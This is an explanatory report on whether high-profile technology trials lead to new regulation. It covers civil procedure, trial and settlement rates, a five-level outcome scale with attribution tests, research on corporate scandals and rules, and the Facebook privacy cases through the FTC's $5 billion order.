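# Do high-profile technology trials change how the industry is regulated?

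## What it means for a trial to change regulation

High-profile technology trials are widely publicized court cases about the conduct of technology companies. American examples include the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the criminal prosecution of the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, and the 2026 trials over social media and its young users. People often credit such cases with changing the law, or predict that they will. Checking this claim requires judging how far officials went in changing regulation after the case, and how much of that they would have done anyway.

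Regulation means binding rules on how an industry operates, usually a statute or a rule that a government agency issues under one. In a trial, by contrast, a judge or jury decides whether a defendant broke existing law, and the decision binds the parties to the case. An appeals court's reading of a statute also binds the courts below it, so a ruling can change what a law means without new legislation or rules, but judges do this sparingly. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu (2026) studied federal opinions in disputes where artificial intelligence played a part and found that judges had mostly applied old doctrines and made little AI-specific law. Yu calls the result "piecemeal" governance, because which harms get a remedy depends on what existing statutes recognize.

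Strictly, a trial is the hearing at which a jury or judge weighs the evidence, and most lawsuits never reach one. In ordinary speech, people use the word for the whole lawsuit.

### From complaint to appeal

A civil case begins when a plaintiff, the party alleging a wrong, files a complaint that describes what the defendant did, explains why the law forbids it and asks for relief. The federal judiciary's guide for journalists lists the main forms of relief as a declaration of the parties' rights, an injunction (an order to do something or to stop doing it) and money. The remedy is what a court orders after finding a violation.

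The defendant generally has 21 days to answer. It can first ask the judge to dismiss the case, often by arguing that the complaint states no legally enforceable claim. When the technology is new, this motion may be the first real test of whether existing law covers the conduct.

If the case survives, it enters discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Much of the outside interest in technology lawsuits comes from discovery, because it can uncover internal emails and research that a company would never volunteer. But discovery does not make this material public. Journalists have no right to attend depositions, where lawyers question witnesses before trial, and the evidence the two sides exchange is not part of the trial record.

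Companies usually also want a protective order, a court order that keeps documents exchanged in discovery confidential. The party asking for one must show good cause, meaning some specific harm that disclosure would do, and Thomson Reuters' *Protective Orders* lists trade secrets and confidential commercial information among the things a judge can shield. For a damaging memo to become public, the company has to give it to the plaintiff's lawyers, the lawyers have to attach it to a motion or show it to a witness in open court, and the judge has to decline to seal it. If the parties settle early, the memo may never leave the lawyers' files.

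After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that no important fact is in dispute and the law clearly favors one side. Whatever is left goes to trial. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, who must reach a unanimous verdict unless the parties agree otherwise. The plaintiff wins by showing that its account is more likely true than not. The judge may settle the remedy later, in separate proceedings. The loser can then appeal. The court of appeals checks whether the trial judge "applied the law correctly", in the words of the federal booklet *Welcome to the Federal Courts*, and does not hear the witnesses again. An appeal can cancel a verdict or a remedy long after the trial, which is one reason to be wary of judging a case's effect in the week the trial ends.

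### Where most cases end

Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, compared with 4.3% in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The latest figure somewhat exaggerates the decline because one district, Northern Florida, accounted for 149,259 of the closures but only 11 of the trials, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by District and Action Taken*. That district handled the litigation over 3M's combat earplugs, which pooled more than 390,000 cases before one judge and ended in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *3M Closes on Defective Earplug Litigation Spanning 390,000 Cases* (2025). Without Northern Florida, the rate is about 0.65%, still far below the 1990 level.

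The other 99% did not all settle. Lawyers often quote a settlement rate of 95%, which Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024), in *Settlement as Construct*, trace to studies that subtracted trials from filings and counted every remaining case as a settlement. They trained language models to read the docket sheets (the courts' running logs) of 346,916 federal civil cases filed in 2016 and 2017. In about 57% of the cases, the parties resolved at least part of the dispute themselves. Only 30% of all cases had an explicit sign of agreement in the log; in the rest of the 57%, the plaintiff dropped claims and the log gave no clear reason. Judges ended many of the remaining cases by dismissal or summary judgment. The study left out pooled proceedings like the earplug litigation, so it describes ordinary lawsuits better than mass ones.

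Famous cases surely reach trial more often than ordinary ones, if only because a trial helps make a case famous. Even so, several of the best-known disputes with technology companies ended in a settlement, and the type of settlement affects how it can be enforced. An ordinary settlement is a contract, so if the company breaks it, the other side has to sue again. A consent decree is a settlement that a court adopts as its own order, so the other side can enforce it by filing a motion for contempt of court, according to the Department of Justice's *Civil Settlement Agreements and Consent Decrees Involving State and Local Governmental Entities* (2023). Consent decrees are rare. Alexander and colleagues found 398 in their whole set, roughly one for every 870 cases.

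### Who sues, and who writes the rules

Only the government can bring a criminal case. It must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a much heavier burden than in a civil case, and a conviction can send a person to prison. Criminal trials are also the exception. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*, 97.7% of federal defendants sentenced in fiscal 2025 had pleaded guilty.

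Anyone with a legal injury can bring a civil case, whether a customer, a rival company, a class of millions, or a government. Who sues affects what the case produces. Private plaintiffs mostly want compensation and have little reason to refuse a good settlement offer, even one that keeps the evidence secret. Government plaintiffs more often want the company to change how it behaves, and the officials who sue may also be able to propose rules or have access to people who can. The distinction isn't strict, because legislatures often rely on private suits to enforce public law. *Private Actions Fill Public Gaps* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) summarizes a study in which Zambrano and colleagues at Stanford counted more than 3,500 provisions in state law that allow such suits.

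New rules for an industry come from several places.

- Congress writes federal statutes. A federal statute can override state laws on the same subject, an effect that lawyers call preemption.
- State legislatures write statutes for their own states, and a large state's law can affect a product everywhere.
- Federal agencies write detailed rules where Congress has given them the authority. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) sets out the usual course: the agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments (typically for at least 30 days), answers them and publishes a final rule.
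- State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, do not write statutes, but they enforce consumer protection law and often sue or negotiate together. Their joint settlements, as NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions* (2021) describes them, commonly combine payments to consumers with terms that change business conduct. (NAAG is the attorneys general's national association.)
- Foreign authorities, such as the European Commission, have their own laws and can act on facts that an American court has established.

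### Six ways a case can affect regulation

1. Discovery and trial can put internal company files in front of lawmakers and the public.
2. A ruling can show whether existing law is enough, and a defeat for the plaintiff may make the case for a new statute better than a victory would.
3. A court's findings can give regulators abroad evidence for cases or rules of their own.
4. A prosecution or lawsuit can prompt an agency to use powers that it had left idle.
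5. The threat of liability can lead an industry to seek, and a legislature to pass, a law that shields it from further suits.
6. The court's order or the parties' settlement can itself work as a rule, binding the defendant and sometimes setting a pattern that its competitors follow.

The closest scholarly counterpart is the law professor Timothy Lytton's *Using Tort Litigation to Enhance Regulatory Policymaking* (2008), which lists six effects drawn from lawsuits against gun makers and over sexual abuse by clergy. His list too includes producing information, putting an issue on officials' agendas and filling gaps in regulation. It adds some subtler effects, such as presenting a problem as an institution's failure instead of one person's misdeed. It leaves out laws that protect the defendants, which would be a serious omission in technology policy.

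### The outcome levels

"The trial led to new regulation" can describe a senator's letter or a statute that has been in force for twenty years. A five-step scale distinguishes these outcomes by recording the furthest step the official response to a case has reached.

| Outcome level | What officials have done |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Sent a letter, opened an inquiry or held a hearing |
| 2 | Introduced a bill or proposed a rule |
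| 3 | Enacted a law or issued a final rule |
| 4 | Kept a law or rule in force through a legal challenge |

Some levels are much harder to reach than others. A single legislator can quickly produce level 1, or introduce a bill that never gets a vote. Level 3 needs a majority, or an agency willing to complete a rulemaking. Level 4 is separate because many regulations are overturned after they are enacted. Courts can strike down a statute that violates the Constitution. They can also vacate an agency's rule if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required procedure. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress also has a fast-track process for overturning rules. A rule that nobody has challenged stays at level 3, which slightly underrates rules too mild to prompt a lawsuit.

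The scale covers what legislators and regulators do, so even a strict verdict or settlement does not raise a case's level by itself. When a court order has the same effect as a rule, the report notes this beside the number. Each case account below ends with the case's level on the scale.

### Why a law that follows a trial may not result from it

The level of regulatory change after a trial does not show whether the trial caused it. The main difficulty is the common-cause problem: one scandal can lead to both the trial and the law. For example, a newspaper might reveal that a company misled its users, prompting the users to sue and legislators to draft a bill. Lawsuits and legislation are both slow, and if the verdict happens to come first, it looks as though it caused the statute, when both resulted from the original story.

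When the same event prompts both lawsuits and new regulation, the lawsuits' own effect can be hard to isolate. Outbreaks of illness from contaminated leafy greens, for example, have led to lawsuits, government rules and industry standards. Lytton (2025), in *A Systems Theory of Tort Law*, argues that the lawsuits shaped the standards through their interaction with press coverage, consumer advocacy and the terms on which insurers would cover growers. If he is right, the outbreaks and the lawsuits both mattered. The same caution seems to apply to technology cases, where a shared cause is a reason to look for evidence of the trial's own contribution but does not prove that there was none.

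Three attribution tests help in looking for it.

The sequence test is whether the proposal is older than the trial. If a bill with the same terms was already in circulation, the trial did not supply the idea, though it may have won the bill votes. The citation test is whether officials relied on the court record. A passing mention of a famous case is weak evidence, since politicians like to cite whatever is in the news, but a committee report that quotes an exhibit nobody had seen before discovery is strong evidence. The comparison test is whether the same change happened in another state or country that heard about the same scandal but had no trial. This is the most informative test when a good comparison exists, but often none does, because news of a big trial reaches other places too.

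An invented case shows how to apply the scale and the tests. A state senator proposes that household devices must get an owner's consent before sending out recordings, and the bill dies in committee. Two years later a newspaper reports that a company's baby monitors have been sending sound from nurseries to advertisers. Parents in the state sue. While their case is in discovery, two neighboring states, where nobody has sued, pass consent laws. At the trial the parents' lawyers produce an email in which an engineer explains that the monitors could store every recording on the device for forty cents a unit, and a manager says no. The jury finds for the parents. The next spring the legislature passes a law that requires both consent and storage on the device. The committee's report quotes the email in support of the storage requirement, and a trade association sues to block the whole law.

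The case is at level 3 and will reach level 4 only if the law survives the association's suit. The trial probably produced the law's storage requirement and had little to do with its consent requirement. The consent requirement fails the sequence test because the senator had proposed it before the scandal broke, and it fails the comparison test because the neighbors adopted it without a trial. The committee also did not cite the court record for it. The storage requirement was in no earlier bill, neither neighbor has it, and the committee took its reasoning from an email that came to light only through discovery. The tests can't show for certain that the trial was the cause, because a rival manufacturer that already stored recordings on its devices might have suggested the same clause to the committee.

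## How often new rules follow corporate scandals

The attribution tests apply to one case at a time, so anyone using them also needs to know how often new rules follow scandals in general, and how often rules arrive without one. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* (Hail, Tahoun and Wang, 2018), an accounting study, has the largest count. It covers 2,244 corporate scandals and 1,081 new regulations in 26 countries between 1800 and 2015, and tests which tended to come first. The journal approved the study's design before the researchers had results, which left them less room to pick the analysis with the most striking outcome.

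### Counting scandals and rules

For each country, the researchers searched the archives of leading newspapers for a fixed list of terms such as "accounting fraud". They added cases from the academic literature and asked local experts to check for gaps. An event counted as an accounting scandal only if it involved financial reporting, violated local moral or legal standards, caused outsiders material harm such as a fall in the share price, and led to a public outcry. That left 888 accounting scandals. Accounting played a smaller part in another 524 scandals, and the remaining 832 were other corporate scandals such as insider trading, bribery and theft.

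The definition of regulation is also broad, covering company and securities laws, stock exchange requirements, accounting standards, European directives and some self-regulation, provided that the change made a real difference to what companies report. Almost everything on the list would be at level 3 of the outcome scale. The list does not include hearings or failed bills.

The researchers then recorded whether each country had a scandal and whether it had a new regulation in each year. Of 4,071 country-years, 29% had at least one scandal and 21% had at least one new regulation. If new regulations arrived at random in 21% of years, about half of all three-year periods would contain one, whether or not a scandal had come before. A single case of a scandal followed by a new regulation is therefore weak evidence that the scandal led to it.

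### Testing which comes first

Scandals and rules both increased as economies grew, so the correlation between their yearly totals (0.87) doesn't show that either leads to the other. Hail and colleagues therefore used a Granger causality test, which checks whether the past values of one series improve a forecast of the other beyond what the other's own past provides. Despite its name, the test shows only that one series helps predict the other.

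For regulation, the equation is roughly this:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b·S + c·R + controls + country effect

Here p is the probability that a country adopts at least one new rule in a given year. S is the share of the previous three years in which the country had a scandal, and R is the share in which it adopted a new rule. The controls are income per person and inflation. The country effect is a separate constant for each country, so the equation compares years within a country, not one country with another. If b is positive, new rules are more likely after scandals, even after accounting for how much the country had been regulating recently. A second equation, with scandals and rules swapped, is used to test whether past rules predict scandals.

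With only the country effects included, b is 1.170. Adding income and inflation cuts it by nearly two thirds, to 0.426. Wealth is presumably a common cause, since richer countries tend to have more listed companies, newspapers, scandals and rules. When the researchers also allow for financial crises and for worldwide waves in particular years, b falls to 0.296 and is only marginally significant.

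The remaining effect of scandals is modest. A scandal in each of the past three years, compared with none, raises the chance of a new rule by about six percentage points. A scandal in only one of those years would raise it by roughly two points. Three straight years of new rules raise the chance of another by 13 points, so a country's recent rule-making is a better predictor of new rules than its scandals are.

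The table gives b and its counterpart from the mirror equation for several subsets of the data. The number in parentheses is the z-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

| Events covered | Do scandals predict later rules? | Do rules predict later scandals? |
|---|---|---|
| All, 1800–2015 | 0.426 (3.07) | 0.656 (4.41) |
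| All, 1800–1945 | 0.186 (0.75) | 0.565 (2.41) |
| All, 1946–2015 | 0.531 (2.26) | 0.671 (2.29) |
| All, 1970–2015 | 0.175 (0.67) | 0.105 (0.36) |
| Accounting scandals and accounting rules only, 1800–2015 | 0.080 (0.37) | 0.653 (2.61) |
| United States only, without controls | 0.905 (1.59) | 1.049 (1.33) |

The accounting-only row does not support the idea that lawmakers tailor new rules to particular scandals. If they did, accounting scandals should predict accounting rules at least as well as scandals of all kinds predict rules of all kinds, but they barely predict them at all. The estimate is noisy, however, because the narrower categories contain fewer events.

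The effect of scandals on regulation may not have disappeared after 1970. Scandals had become so common that Japan had only eight years without one and Britain only six, which left few quiet years to compare with scandal years. The estimate for this period is 0.175, but its margin of error runs from about −0.34 to 0.69, a range that includes the full-period figure. The method also misses the quickest responses, because it looks only at scandals from earlier calendar years. For example, WorldCom's accounting fraud came to light in June 2002, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which tightened corporate reporting, the following month, so the equation does not attribute any of that law to WorldCom. Hail and colleagues suggest that regulators may have become faster.

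When each country is analyzed separately, scandals predict later rules in 14 of the 26, most strongly in Israel, Greece, South Korea and India. Chance alone would produce only one or two. But those estimates include no controls. When income and inflation are controlled for, the result holds only in Greece, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The United States, home to most of the famous technology trials, is not among the 14, although it had the most scandals (230). Its estimate is positive but too imprecise to be conclusive.

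### Rules that come before scandals

Scandals are also more likely after new rules. Three years of rulemaking in a row raise the chance of a scandal by about 12 percentage points, twice the effect that scandals have on rulemaking. Hail and colleagues offer several explanations but cannot choose between them. Managers may move their misconduct to areas that the new rule doesn't reach, regulators may fail to enforce it, or the rule may backfire. The rule may also give the authorities a way to call the conduct illegal, in which case a rise in scandals is a sign that the rule is working. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 fits this last explanation. It made it a crime to bribe foreign officials, which companies had treated as a normal business expense. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, brought 8 cases under the act in its first ten years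 and more than 50 in its first twenty.

Rules also seem to spread across borders more readily than reactions to scandals do. In an unplanned further analysis, new British rules predicted later rules in the other countries (0.289, z = 2.02), while British scandals did not do so reliably (0.192, z = 1.33). French rules had a stronger effect (0.512) than French scandals (0.215). This complicates the comparison test for trials, because a country with no trial may copy its neighbor's rule, in which case the neighbor's trial could have mattered in both places.

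### From accounting scandals to technology trials

The data could include a scandal even if no one filed a lawsuit. The researchers dated each scandal to its first discussion in the press, and a trial may come years later, often outside the three-year window. Their estimates therefore cover exposure by any route, and the additional effect of a trial could be larger or smaller. Technology companies appear mainly because of financial misconduct, as in the mid-2000s, when several backdated employees' stock options. A privacy breach or an unlawful monopoly would not normally qualify. The researchers also did not match rules to scandals by subject, so a new disclosure standard counts as following an unrelated embezzlement.

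Accounting also has standing bodies dedicated to writing its rules. Technology in the United States depends mostly on Congress, state legislatures and agencies with other duties, so its usual rate of new rules is probably lower. A new rule would therefore be less likely to follow a technology scandal, but if one did, the timing would be less likely to be a coincidence.

### Why exposure might move lawmakers

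Political scientists have mostly explained even a weak tendency for laws to follow scandals by how issues compete for lawmakers' time. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (John Kingdon, 1984) describes three streams that usually run separately: problems people have noticed, proposals specialists have developed, and the political mood, including who holds office. A law becomes possible when the streams meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. Windows close quickly, so advocates keep proposals ready and attach them to whichever problem comes along. If that is right, many laws that follow a trial will fail the sequence test even when they would not have passed at that time without the trial.

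Some sudden calamities create an opportunity for policy change by themselves, because they turn the attention of citizens and policymakers to a problem. Political scientists call them focusing events. Birkland's *After Disaster* compared what followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, using news coverage and testimony to Congress to track attention. Some disasters changed policy and others did not. The 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* is a well-known example of one that did. Bills on liability for spills had been stuck in Congress for more than a decade, and the Oil Pollution Act became law the year after the spill.

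A trial is an unusual focusing event because its date is known in advance and the harm is usually old news. It adds weeks of fresh coverage and perhaps a previously unseen document. *Political Generativity of Climate Litigation* (Levy, 2019) uses a psychological theory that fits trials better, the availability cascade. People judge a risk partly by how easily examples come to mind, so each round of publicity makes the risk seem more serious, which produces more publicity. Levy argues that novel suits can lead to new environmental law whether they win or lose, using the example of *Juliana*, in which 21 children and teenagers sued the US government over carbon dioxide emissions. Judges eventually dismissed *Juliana* without a trial. The theory explains how even a losing case could move lawmakers, but it is hard to test without measuring attention directly, because it allows for new law after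 either a win or a loss.

### Should lawsuits make policy?

Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether lawsuits should influence regulation in this way. Kessler's *Introduction* (2010) to a collection on the subject describes the conventional alternative, in which expert agencies write fairly specific rules under the oversight of elected politicians. In a lawsuit, a judge or jury instead applies a general standard, such as reasonable care, to one past dispute.

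Critics mainly object to negotiated settlements. The complaint in Viscusi's *Regulation through Litigation* (2002) is that plaintiffs use the threat of huge damages to make companies accept regulatory terms with less public input and accountability than ordinary rulemaking. People affected by the terms get no chance to comment, and no legislator has to vote. The usual example is the tobacco settlement, in which cigarette makers agreed to restrict their advertising. *The Complementary Role of Tort Litigation in Regulating the Gun Industry* (2005) presents the constitutional objection that policy belongs to legislatures and that courts, which see one dispute at a time, lack the broad perspective needed to make it well.

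Levin and Lytton (2025) argue in *Using Public Nuisance Litigation to Address Industrywide Misconduct* that legislatures often invite courts to regulate through litigation. Many have written the common-law idea of public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that everybody shares, into a statute and left judges to interpret it. They see this as a legislative choice no less legitimate than giving discretion to an agency. This is a good reply to the charge that courts have taken power nobody gave them, at least in states with such statutes. It does less to address the worry about participation, because the lawyers for the two sides can negotiate a settlement without consulting anybody else.

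Defenders of lawsuits have a stronger case on information, because an agency often depends on the companies it regulates for the facts about their products. Wagner (2006) argues in *When All Else Fails* that when manufacturers conceal what is needed to judge a product's safety, a lawsuit is sometimes the only way to make the product safer. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors strong regulation, says that federal action on drug labels often trails the evidence by several years, and that lawsuits can uncover facts that prompt new safety rules.

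Wagner's claim depends on the lawsuit giving the agency new information. A suit adds little when the agency already has the data or can demand it, and the agency may learn nothing if a protective order keeps the documents sealed. Lawsuits also have drawbacks. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes regulation, found that liability had sometimes encouraged safety measures. It also found that courts make erratic awards and handle uncertainty badly, which hurts new products most, including the many that technology companies sell.

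The other defense is that a lawsuit can force officials to take up an issue they would have preferred to leave alone. *Clergy Sexual Abuse Litigation* credits private suits with bringing the abuse to light, presenting it as an institutional failure of the Catholic Church, and putting it before police and state governments. Ewing and Kysar argue in the *Yale Law Journal* that judges should accept this role, because when no other part of government responds to a serious harm, even a claim that is unlikely to succeed can prompt the rest of government to act. A company with a good defense might reasonably object to paying legal costs for that purpose.

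### Whether courts can produce change alone

Gerald Rosenberg is skeptical for a different reason. In *The Hollow Hope*, first published in 1991, Rosenberg (2023) concludes that US courts "can almost never be effective producers of significant social reform". Judges have limited rights to work with, rarely stray far from the elected branches and have little power to enforce their rulings. They succeed only with help, for instance when officials want a court order as cover for something they already hoped to do. His best-known example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools. Ten years later, only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The figure jumped after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed federal officials to withhold money from segregated schools.

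In *Rights at Work* (1994), Michael McCann replied that Rosenberg had looked for effects in the wrong place. McCann studied campaigns for equal pay between jobs of comparable worth, many of them in occupations dominated by women. The courts turned against the legal theory fairly early, but the suits had raised workers' expectations, drawn people into unions and given negotiators something to threaten employers with. Some of the raises came through bargaining. On this view, the ruling matters less than how people use the lawsuit while it is going on.

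In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, Rosenberg says critics misread his book as claiming that courts are irrelevant. He still argues that *Brown* contributed little or nothing to civil rights, and he suspects this draws more criticism than his similar argument about abortion because *Brown* became a national symbol of equality. He and McCann disagree less than it seems, because Rosenberg asks what a ruling achieves by its own force, while McCann asks what organized people can get out of a case. McCann's version seems more useful for technology trials, since an embarrassing email can have an effect without enforcement, but only if a legislator or campaign group is ready to use it. *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts* (Dixon 2024), a review of the latest edition of Rosenberg's book, adds that recent Supreme Court decisions show courts can also block or reverse reform.

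In 2008, *Using Tort Litigation to Enhance Regulatory Policymaking* proposed ways to measure each of its six effects, but nobody seems to have built a dataset of lawsuits and later bills to compare with the one on scandals and rules. The closest recent work, *Legislating for Litigation*, finds that when Congress expects private lawsuits to carry out a statute, it settles more of the policy questions itself, writes the law in greater detail and draws more on agencies' rulemaking expertise. The paper's explanation, which is close to the critics' own worry, is that legislators know courts will be hard to control later. Some of the influence of lawsuits on regulation therefore comes before anyone has sued, and comparing the rules before and after a trial would miss it.

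## How company files reach lawmakers: the Facebook privacy cases

One of the better arguments for letting lawsuits influence policy is that they reveal facts officials could not get otherwise. Facebook, renamed Meta in 2021, is a good test of this argument. It has faced privacy suits over its handling of users' data for more than a decade, and one of them brought out some of its most candid emails. Legislators in the United States and Europe were writing privacy rules during the same years, so the timing of the suits and the rules can be compared.

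### From a company server to a hearing room

A plaintiff's lawyers begin by asking for categories of documents, such as every email about a certain feature. The company's lawyers search for them, remove what they consider irrelevant or legally privileged, and hand over the rest with a serial number on each page. In a large case, they can hand over millions of pages.

In big commercial cases, the judge usually signs one protective order covering all the documents the two sides exchange. The company's lawyers then decide, before any judge has reviewed the pages, which ones to stamp "confidential" and which to put under a stricter label that keeps them from the other side's own employees. The plaintiff can challenge a label, and the company must then justify it, but the plaintiff's lawyers can already read the document and gain little by making it available to others.

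The public is more likely to see a company document once a lawyer attaches it to a court filing, because American courts recognize a general right to inspect the records that judges rely on. In the federal courts that cover Silicon Valley, a company that wants to seal an exhibit to a motion about the merits must generally show "compelling reasons", a harder standard to meet than the good cause required for a protective order. Outsiders can join a case just to argue about sealing. Reveal, an investigative news outlet, did so in a lawsuit over charges children had run up in Facebook games. The parties had settled years earlier, but in January 2019 the court unsealed 135 pages of memos, strategy papers and employees' emails. Two senators wrote to Facebook about them within weeks.

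A trial is the surest way for internal company documents to become public. Once a lawyer shows a document to a witness in open court, reporters can quote it the same day, and legislators' staff usually learn of it from the press. A member of Congress can then read it aloud to an executive at a hearing, enter it into the hearing record, or press the committee to subpoena the company for the rest of the file. A protective order in a private lawsuit doesn't normally stop Congress from demanding the documents from the company itself.

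### Where documents get stuck

Privilege lets a company withhold confidential requests for legal advice and, in most circumstances, papers it prepared because it expected to be sued. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, Facebook had an outside law firm direct its review of apps that might have misused data, then claimed legal protection for the results when the Massachusetts attorney general demanded them. In 2021, three years after the scandal, the state's highest court accepted that Facebook had done the work in anticipation of litigation, but found that the attorney general needed the factual material enough to get it.

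A company can also delay handing over documents. In the users' class action over Cambridge Analytica, the judge ordered Facebook and its law firm in 2023 to pay about $925,000 for obstructing discovery. Some records no longer exist by the time someone asks for them, such as the chat messages that Google let its employees delete. When a case settles, the protective order typically requires the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents.

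### Cambridge Analytica and the California act

Starting in 2010, Facebook gave app developers data about the people who installed their apps and about those people's friends, including the friends' photos, religion and political views. The friends could prevent this only by finding a separate settings page, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, objected to this in 2011. Facebook accepted an order, which became final in August 2012, forbidding it to mislead users about their control over their data. Four months later, it removed the privacy-page notice that warned users their friends could share their information with apps.

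Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used this access to collect data through a quiz app and sold it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. In Washington, D.C., 852 people installed the app, but it collected data on more than 340,000 other residents. *The Guardian* first reported the harvesting in December 2015, but the report drew little response. The SEC (2019) alleged that Facebook knew about the sale by that month but told investors for the next two years that such misuse was only a hypothetical risk.

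The public outcry came in March 2018, after Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, gave his account to journalists. Facebook suspended the firm on March 16, and *The Guardian* published its story the next day, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2024), a set of filings from a later investor suit. The disclosures did not come from litigation. The FTC announced a new investigation that month, and Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress in April.

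California passed a privacy law within about 100 days of the scandal. Alastair Mactaggart, a real estate developer, had drafted one in 2017 and was collecting signatures to put it on the November 2018 ballot. Facebook had given $200,000 to the campaign against it but withdrew in April, after the scandal. By May, Mactaggart had more than 600,000 signatures. He offered to drop the measure if the legislature passed a similar law by June 28, the last day for withdrawing it. Companies disliked both versions, but legislators could amend their own law far more easily than one the voters had approved. Both houses passed the California Consumer Privacy Act unanimously on June 28, and the governor signed it the same day. It gave residents the right to know what data a company collects about them, to have it deleted and to stop its sale.

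On the sequence test, the proposal came before the scandal, and the scandal came before any relevant courtroom disclosure. The citation test gives the same result, since the act's findings name Cambridge Analytica and the congressional hearings that followed but do not rely on a court record. The scandal probably still made a difference, because the opposition lost its best-known backer over it and defeat at the ballot began to look more likely. This is close to John Kingdon's idea of a policy window, in which events give an existing proposal a chance to pass.

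### The Six4Three files

The most famous documents came out six months later. Six4Three, a small California company, had made an app that searched Facebook friends' photos for people in swimwear. It sued in 2015, after Facebook cut off developers' access to friends' data. It alleged that Facebook had attracted developers by promising them that data, then used its control over access to extract money from them or damage their businesses. Through discovery, Six4Three obtained a large set of internal Facebook emails, which the state court in San Mateo kept under seal.

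In November 2018 the company's founder, Ted Kramer, visited London on business. On November 19 a parliamentary committee investigating disinformation ordered him to hand over the files. UK Parliament's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* page lists a special report, dated November 21, on his failure to comply. He handed them over rather than risk being found in contempt of Parliament, according to the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019). The committee published 250 pages on December 5 and more the following February. The disclosure had defeated the California judge's order, and the judge made Kramer give up his laptop for examination.

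The files reached legislators without a trial or a ruling on unsealing, because a foreign parliament could compel a man who happened to be within its reach to hand them over. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how often trials or unsealing rulings get files to lawmakers, but it does give a good idea of what a sealed file can contain.

- In September 2013 an employee proposed telling app developers that they had to spend $250,000 a year on Facebook's mobile advertising to keep their access to data. Apps that spent nothing would lose it.
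- Zuckerberg had suggested in October 2012 charging developers perhaps ten cents per user per year to read data, with credit for whatever they spent on Facebook's advertising or payment products.
- On the day in January 2013 that Twitter launched Vine, a video app, a Facebook executive proposed cutting off its access to users' friend lists. Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it."
- In February 2015 an employee described a plan to collect call and text records from Android phones as "a pretty high-risk thing to do from a PR perspective", and expected the company to go ahead anyway.

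Within four hours of the publication, Zuckerberg wrote that the emails were only part of the company's discussions, and that Facebook had restricted access in 2014 to stop developers from abusing people's data. The first point has some force, because Facebook's opponent in a lawsuit had picked these documents out of a much larger set. An exchange at a hearing on November 27, which included members of nine national parliaments (House of Commons, 2018), is a reason for caution about relying on such selections. Damian Collins, the committee's chair, asked a Facebook vice president about an email in which an engineer had reported Russian internet addresses pulling billions of data points a day. Facebook responded that its engineers had looked into it and found no Russian activity.

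The claim about protecting users is harder to accept. A rule against abusive apps does not require developers to buy advertising, and the committee reported that Facebook could not name any business it had excluded for a serious data breach. The committee concluded that Facebook had "intentionally and knowingly violated both data privacy and anti-competition laws", but no court had found that, and the committee had not held anything like a trial.

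### What British officials did with them

Several steps often linked to the files happened before their publication. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, was adopted in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. The committee asked for an audit of the social media advertising market in July 2018. In October 2018, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum under the old law.

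The files led the committee to make new requests. It asked the data protection regulator to investigate how Facebook traded data with developers, and it asked the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to examine whether Facebook was using its position to decide which other businesses succeeded. The government replied in May 2019. It accepted the advertising audit and a new regulatory framework for social media but rejected the call for an investigation of Facebook's practices, according to SCL's *Government publishes response to Committee report on Disinformation* (2019). It did so partly because the CMA chooses its own cases. The framework would rest on a statutory duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The government had already set out this duty in its own policy paper, according to the law firm Wiggin's *DCMS Select Committee publishes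 Government’s Response to its final report on Disinformation*. The plan for this framework became the Online Safety Act in 2023. The rejected investigation was the request that relied most directly on the emails, but the government also rejected some requests that did not depend on them, such as a review of the laws that protect elections.

The CMA examined the subject of the Six4Three suit, developers' access to Facebook data, in its own study of online advertising. An appendix to the study, the UK government's *Facebook Platform and API access*, describes how that access changed over time. The appendix draws on Facebook's own explanations, so the emails may have prompted the CMA's questions but not been its source for the answers. In June 2021 the CMA opened a competition investigation that followed from the study, and Meta had offered binding commitments by the time of the CMA (2023) consultation.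 But that investigation concerned Meta's use of data from its advertisers, a different complaint from Six4Three's.

### The FTC's $5 billion order

To settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order, Facebook agreed in July 2019 to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a new corporate structure for privacy decisions (FTC, 2019). The new order requires an independent privacy committee on the board and regular compliance certifications from Zuckerberg personally. It binds only Facebook, but it works much like a detailed regulation for the company. Two of the five commissioners voted against it, partly because they thought it left the company's business model unchanged.

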